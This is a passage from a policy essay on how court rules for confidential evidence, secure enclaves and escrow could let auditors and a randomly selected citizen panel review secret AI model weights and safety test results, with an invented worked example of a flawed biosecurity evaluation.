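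Courts protect reviewers from this kind of exposure by restricting what the producing party may monitor. Bucknall and his co-authors look instead to cryptography and specialised hardware. With homomorphic encryption, for example, an auditor could send an encrypted question. The company's computers would calculate the answer without decrypting the question, and only the auditor could read the result. The auditor would never receive the model's weights. But this takes far more computing power than running the model normally, which makes it impractical for the largest models.

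Hardware is faster. Some processors can set aside a "secure enclave", a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. An audit in an enclave could go roughly as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test and release only the final scores.
2. The processor loads the program and issues a signed statement containing its checksum, which both sides verify.
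3. The company sends in its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in her encrypted questions.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases the scores.

The signed statement can also include a checksum of the weights, so the auditor could confirm which version of the model she was testing. She would still need evidence that the company gives its customers the same version, and she must trust the maker of the processor. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, especially with physical access to the machine. Placing the machine with a neutral escrow agent, as Delaware does with source code, would reduce that risk.

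Enclaves are better suited to tests that both sides can specify in advance than to open-ended investigation, in which an auditor sees something odd and wants to look at another layer or set of training records. Each new request would need a new agreement about what the enclave may release, and releasing enough weights or activations would remove the protection that persuaded the company to take part.

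## Court rules applied to a citizen panel reviewing model weights and test results

AI companies choose the specialist auditors who examine their models. A citizen panel would instead consist of laypeople chosen by lottery. Juries already decide cases on secret evidence that expert reviewers have searched on their behalf, so a similar panel could in principle judge secret safety tests. Several writers have proposed giving citizens a role in governing AI, but they say little about secret evidence.

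### What existing proposals say about access

A citizens' assembly, or a citizen jury if it is small, brings together members of the public to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. As *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) explains, organisers usually invite a large random sample of the population. An algorithm then picks members at random from the volunteers, within quotas that make the group resemble the population.

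Assemblies of this kind have already discussed AI. Tech Policy Press' *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* describes one in which 40 randomly selected American residents met by videoconference over eight days. In November 2025, another 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Both groups considered AI policy broadly, not whether a company should release a particular model.

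Companies decide for themselves whether to deploy a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy that gives this decision to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. They then share the decision and the report behind it with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, while the public gets key information "not including sensitive details". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers across the industry know how their models performed in internal evaluations, but much of this information remains undisclosed.

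*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to giving citizens a say in releases. It lists the safety thresholds a model must meet before release among the decisions that might belong to a democratic process. It also grades how much power a company hands over. At level 1, citizens only advise. At level 2, their decision takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed in advance, and at level 3 it is binding. The framework's criteria include whether participants take critical information into account and whether outsiders can verify the reasons for a decision, but it does not explain how to meet either criterion when the information is secret.

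Other proposals mostly avoid the problem by giving citizens a different job. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* proposes that a global assembly set red lines and an expert body turn them into standards. The assembly would not approve individual classified operations. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests that 100 citizens receive a three-month briefing and then choose three "constitutions", the documents that set a model's values. A government body would test the models trained on them. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, wants a worldwide consultation on what AI is for.

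Antoine Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes citizen juries for "Safety Review", with an open ledger of every hearing, vote and expert brief. An open ledger would work only if the evidence were fit to publish.

*What an AI Citizens Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) gives a reason for keeping some evidence from citizens. Sharing the details of a technical incident with them might create "information hazards", meaning knowledge that could help someone do harm. The paper also describes assemblies as poorly suited to diagnosing such incidents because they work slowly and lack the expertise. It considers them good at deciding how much risk a society should accept and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

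None of these proposals specifies how citizens would examine confidential evidence, and there appears to be no published protocol for it. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), a comment on OpenAI's experiments with public input, questioned whether a larger exercise could be transparent when the company disclosed neither its training data nor its safeguards. It accepted that OpenAI had good reasons not to disclose everything.

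Deciding whether to release a model involves both the values that are sensibly left to citizens and the evidence left to experts. Whether the tests are convincing enough depends partly on how much doubt is tolerable. If experts decide this alone, they will apply their own tolerance for doubt, because they don't yet have a settled standard. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), methods for building a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, are still new, and guidance on fitting risk results into one is underdeveloped.

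### Code, weights and test data as secrets

Experts can read source code, but they learn about a model's weights mainly from experiments, as in the OpenAI copyright cases. This partly favours lay people. The jurors in Bookout v. Toyota could not check Barr's reading of the code, but a citizen can read a model's answer, see whether it refused a request, and suggest what to ask next. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* examines the public's role in red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

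Weights also leak differently from code. Someone who copied a trillion weights by hand, at one a second without rest, would need about 31,700 years. A one-gigabit-per-second network connection could transmit them in about four and a half hours if each weight took up two bytes. Limits on notes and printouts therefore do little to protect weights, but removing every network connection protects them well, as long as guards also keep storage devices out of the room.

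Evaluation data needs different safeguards from model weights because much of it is short and readable. A reviewer could memorise a hidden test question, or the crucial step of a dangerous method that a model revealed, and neither guards nor a disconnected computer would stop her from leaving with it. It helps more to limit how many people see each item, and to show counts or descriptions instead where these are enough.

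| Secret | How an outsider learns from it | Most likely way out | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Reading it and running it | Copied files, printouts, remembered ideas | Offline computer, limits on printing |
| Model weights | Experiments | Electronic copying | No network, no storage devices |
| Evaluation data | Reading it | Memory, notes, conversation | Limits on who sees each item |

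Total scores are usually safe to publish. A failure rate of 2 percent tells nobody what the questions were.

### A panel of 24

In this invented example, a developer wants to release a new model, and 24 citizens must decide whether its tests support the release. According to the *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a citizen jury usually has 12 to 24 members, lasts two to seven days, and works best with a clearly defined question. This panel sits for six days. It meets in person, because a member watching from home could photograph the screen.

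In the illustration, the panel decides whether the tests show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model gives usable help with a banned biological procedure in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. An earlier assembly set that limit in public, which required no secret evidence. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that society must settle the acceptable failure rate through public deliberation before certification, because test results cannot show what rate is acceptable. The panel has level 2 power in the scheme of Ovadya and colleagues, who use release decisions as an example of what a company might place at that level.

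| Court device | Use in the panel | Difference from court practice |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Four experts spend a month searching the test records and running experiments, looking for weaknesses in the developer's claim | A public body pays them, since there is no plaintiff |
| Jurors | The 24 citizens see selected exhibits, question the reviewers and the developer, and vote | They publish their reasons |
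| Escrow agent | An independent custodian controls the machine and confirms that it holds the version due for release | The machine is an isolated group of processors, not a workstation |
| Jury-only screens | Citizens see some exhibits that the public gallery does not | The most dangerous items stay off the citizens' screens too |
| Numbered secrets | Speakers refer to restricted items by number and subject | A public list gives every number and subject |
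| Rulings on secrecy | A retired judge with a technical adviser decides what stays secret | Commercial secrets and hazards face different tests |

The judge could not rule on every file in advance, but the model order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California offers a solution. When a party opens original documents for inspection, all of them count as attorneys' eyes only at first. The owner labels pages only after the other side has said which ones it wants copied. The reviewers would likewise see everything in the locked room, and the judge would rule only on the few dozen items they wanted to show the panel.

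The developer would have to justify secrecy for each item. For commercial secrets, the panel could also copy the court's rule that a challenged confidentiality label lapses if the owner fails to defend it in time, since a company can fairly lose a trade secret by missing a deadline. The panel should not apply that rule to hazardous information, because a missed deadline could then expose the public to a dangerous method.

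Random selection makes it harder for someone to join the panel to steal secrets. Suppose a country has 50 million adults and the organisers invite 20,000 of them, of whom 600 volunteer. A would-be thief has a 1 in 2,500 chance of being invited and then roughly a 1 in 25 chance of being selected, or about 1 in 62,500 overall. Reviewers need much stricter vetting because anyone can apply to become one. For the citizens, a role test like the one in *U.S. Steel* would probably be enough, excluding people who work for an AI developer or have a large financial stake in one. The organisers would also keep members' names private until the vote to protect them from bribes and threats.

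Each citizen would sign a short undertaking, as the model order suggests for mock jurors. That order also covers conversations that might reveal protected material, and its confidentiality duties last until the owner or a court lifts them. That is a lot to ask of someone who volunteered for six days, so the undertaking could end the duty after three years for commercial secrets and keep it in force for information about hazards.

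### One test result, from the locked room to the public reasons

The developer reports that its testers made 3,000 attempts to obtain the banned procedure and that the model never gave usable help. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model at the limit would produce such a clean result only 5 percent of the time, so the report just meets the 95 percent standard. This assumes the attempts were independent and resembled what real users would try.

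In the locked room, a reviewer opens the raw log behind the report. The server timed out on 400 of the prompts, and the scoring program counted each missing answer as a refusal. That leaves 2,600 real attempts. If the model gave usable answers at the limit of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in that many attempts would be 0.999²⁶⁰⁰, or about 7 percent, so the developer has missed the standard. The custodian reruns the 400 prompts. Two of the answers look usable, and two outside specialists who already work with such material independently confirm that they are.

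The reviewer wants to show the panel the log, the prompts and the two answers, and numbers them Exhibits 14, 15 and 16. The developer asks the judge to keep all three secret. Because the answers are dangerous, the judge lets only the reviewers and the specialists see them. She lets the panel, but not the gallery, see five of the prompts, which the custodian will then retire from future tests. She refuses to hide the number of time-outs, because it embarrasses the developer but would be of little use to a competitor.

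At the hearing, the gallery's screens show the counts, and the panel's screens also show the five prompts. The developer points out that two failures in 3,000 attempts is one in 1,500, which is within the limit. The reviewer answers that a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce two or fewer failures about 42 percent of the time, so the result can't establish that this model's rate is lower than one in 1,000.

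A citizen asks whether the two failures had anything in common. The reviewer says in open session that both came from Group C, which made up a tenth of the test prompts, but does not say what kind of prompts the group contains. The citizen asks for more tests from that group. The reviewers run 1,000 variations overnight, and the specialists judge seven of the answers usable.

The two sides now disagree about what the limit means. If Group C accounts for a tenth of all attempts, a failure rate of seven in 1,000 within it adds only about 0.7 in 1,000 to the overall rate, so the developer says the model is probably within the limit. The reviewers reply that a person who discovers which prompts work will keep using them. Statistics can't settle whether the overall rate or the rate within Group C matters more, so this is a suitable question for citizens.

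The panel votes 18 to 6 that the tests do not support release. In its published reasons, it cites the 400 time-outs, the two failures and the overnight result, and refers to the restricted exhibits by number. It also states that no citizen saw the two answers and that it relied on the specialists, whom it names. The judge checks the draft only for secrets. The developer may correct factual errors but can't change the conclusion, much as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. They also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. The developer can therefore ask for a new review if it retrains the model to refuse Group C prompts. It could instead veto the decision, but only through the procedure agreed in advance, which in this design requires it to publish its reasons.

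### The missing opponent

A lawsuit gives someone a strong reason to attack each claim. Barr's team spent about 18 months on Toyota's code because its clients might lose their cases if the team found nothing. Nobody would suffer a comparable loss if the panel's reviewers overlooked the time-outs.

The design creates an opponent for the developer by instructing the reviewers to look for weaknesses. The developer's experts then respond to the reviewers in front of the citizens. Public defenders play a similar role in criminal trials, where they are publicly funded to contest the prosecution's evidence.

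But a public defender has a client who can complain about poor work, while the reviewers' only client would be a public body, which might not notice it. Some reviewers might also hope to work for an AI company later. Above all, opponents in court can question a company's employees under oath and ask a judge to punish it for hiding records. The reviewers in the illustration found the problem because they had the raw log, but in a voluntary review the developer could have supplied only the summary. The panel would therefore need a statute giving its reviewers some of a litigant's powers.

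### Who chooses what the panel sees

The reviewers might examine hundreds of thousands of records and show the citizens about 60. Whoever selects those 60 has great influence over the result. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) raises this problem about software that chooses which arguments deliberating citizens read. It argues that people who cannot recompute why they saw a particular item are "receiving a service" rather than exercising judgement.

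The organisers could meet part of this demand by publishing the selection rules before the review starts. The reviewers might choose 20 exhibits and the developer another 20. The custodian could draw a final 20 transcripts at random, using a formula that anyone with the list of identifiers can repeat, like the one in Disney v. Midjourney. The citizens could then ask for more, as they did with Group C.

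Random selection protects the citizens against a misleading picture of the model's ordinary behaviour, but it is poor at finding rare failures. If two transcripts out of 3,000 contain a failure, a random sample of 20 has only about a 1.3 percent chance of including either. The citizens still depend on the reviewers for the evidence that matters most. They also cannot ask about a category of test that nobody has mentioned.

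The choice of question also limits what a panel considers. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future*, a study of citizen juries on AI ethics, found that the juries narrowed the problems participants could raise. A panel that must rule on one failure rate can't easily object that the developer tested for the wrong danger. Letting members add a public statement of such concerns would help, but the developer would have no duty to act on it.

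### Citizens with no licence to lose

Most citizens, like most jurors, have no professional licence to lose if they leak confidential material. Courts still trust jurors with trade secrets, partly because jurors who disclose them can be held in contempt. A company that set up a panel by contract could only sue members who leaked, so a contempt penalty would require a statute.

Even with the threat of contempt, the number of people matters. Suppose that each citizen has a 2 percent chance of telling someone a memorable secret. The chance that at least one of the 24 does so is:

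1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.38

With four people, it falls to about 8 percent. The 2 percent is invented, but the calculation shows why the design gives the citizens few secrets they could usefully repeat. They never go near the weights, the custodian retires the prompts they see, and they know the dangerous answers only by the label "Exhibit 16."

This works less well for a commercial secret that is short and central to the decision. If the developer's defence depends on an unannounced safeguard, the citizens must learn roughly what it is to judge it. A member could then describe it to a journalist in one sentence, and investigators might never find out which of the 24 had talked. The developer would have to accept that risk or defend its model without mentioning the safeguard.

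### Hazards worse than a commercial loss

Court rules are based on the assumption that a leak causes financial loss. Retrieving copies and awarding costs do little once a method for making a weapon is circulating. On this view, no citizen should see such material, which is close to Xiyue's position on technical incidents.

Under this design, the conclusion still applies to the material itself, but the citizens can decide what follows from it. They needed to know that the two answers were usable but did not need to see their contents. Similarly, in American criminal courts, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 allows a judge to let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence.

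This arrangement leaves the citizens with the least to examine when the danger is greatest. If the two specialists had disagreed about whether the answers were usable, the panel could only have compared their qualifications and manner, because the specialists could not have explained their reasons in full. Some findings are also hazardous even in summary. For example, people could learn from a statement that a model found a new and easier route to a weapon that such a route exists.

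A government may withhold some evidence from the panel entirely. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified framework for assessing AI models' cyber capabilities. A developer can't waive the government's secrecy, so a panel might have to rule on a model without knowing how it performed in the official tests.

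### Reasons the public cannot check

Ovadya and colleagues ask how far people outside a democratic process can see, understand and verify the reasons for its decisions. A panel that relies on sealed exhibits will do worse on this measure than an ordinary citizens' assembly. One Project cites a poll in which 66 percent of Americans supported citizen panels that help set AI rules, but those supporters may not accept a verdict based on evidence they cannot see.

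Courts face the same difficulty when they seal part of a record. Appeals partly address it, because the higher court can read the sealed material. The panel could likewise send its complete record to a second judge, who would check that the published reasons were accurate and the redactions necessary. The commercial exhibits could become public after three years, when the citizens' duty to protect them ends, and members could then explain their votes in detail.

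The public has to trust the second judge too, and the hazardous exhibits might never become public. How much this matters depends on what decided the case. In the illustration, readers can repeat the calculations from the published counts and see why two failures in 3,000 attempts are not good enough, but they have to trust that the answers were usable and that the log was genuine. If the vote had depended on how dangerous the answers were, readers could have checked almost nothing in the published reasons.
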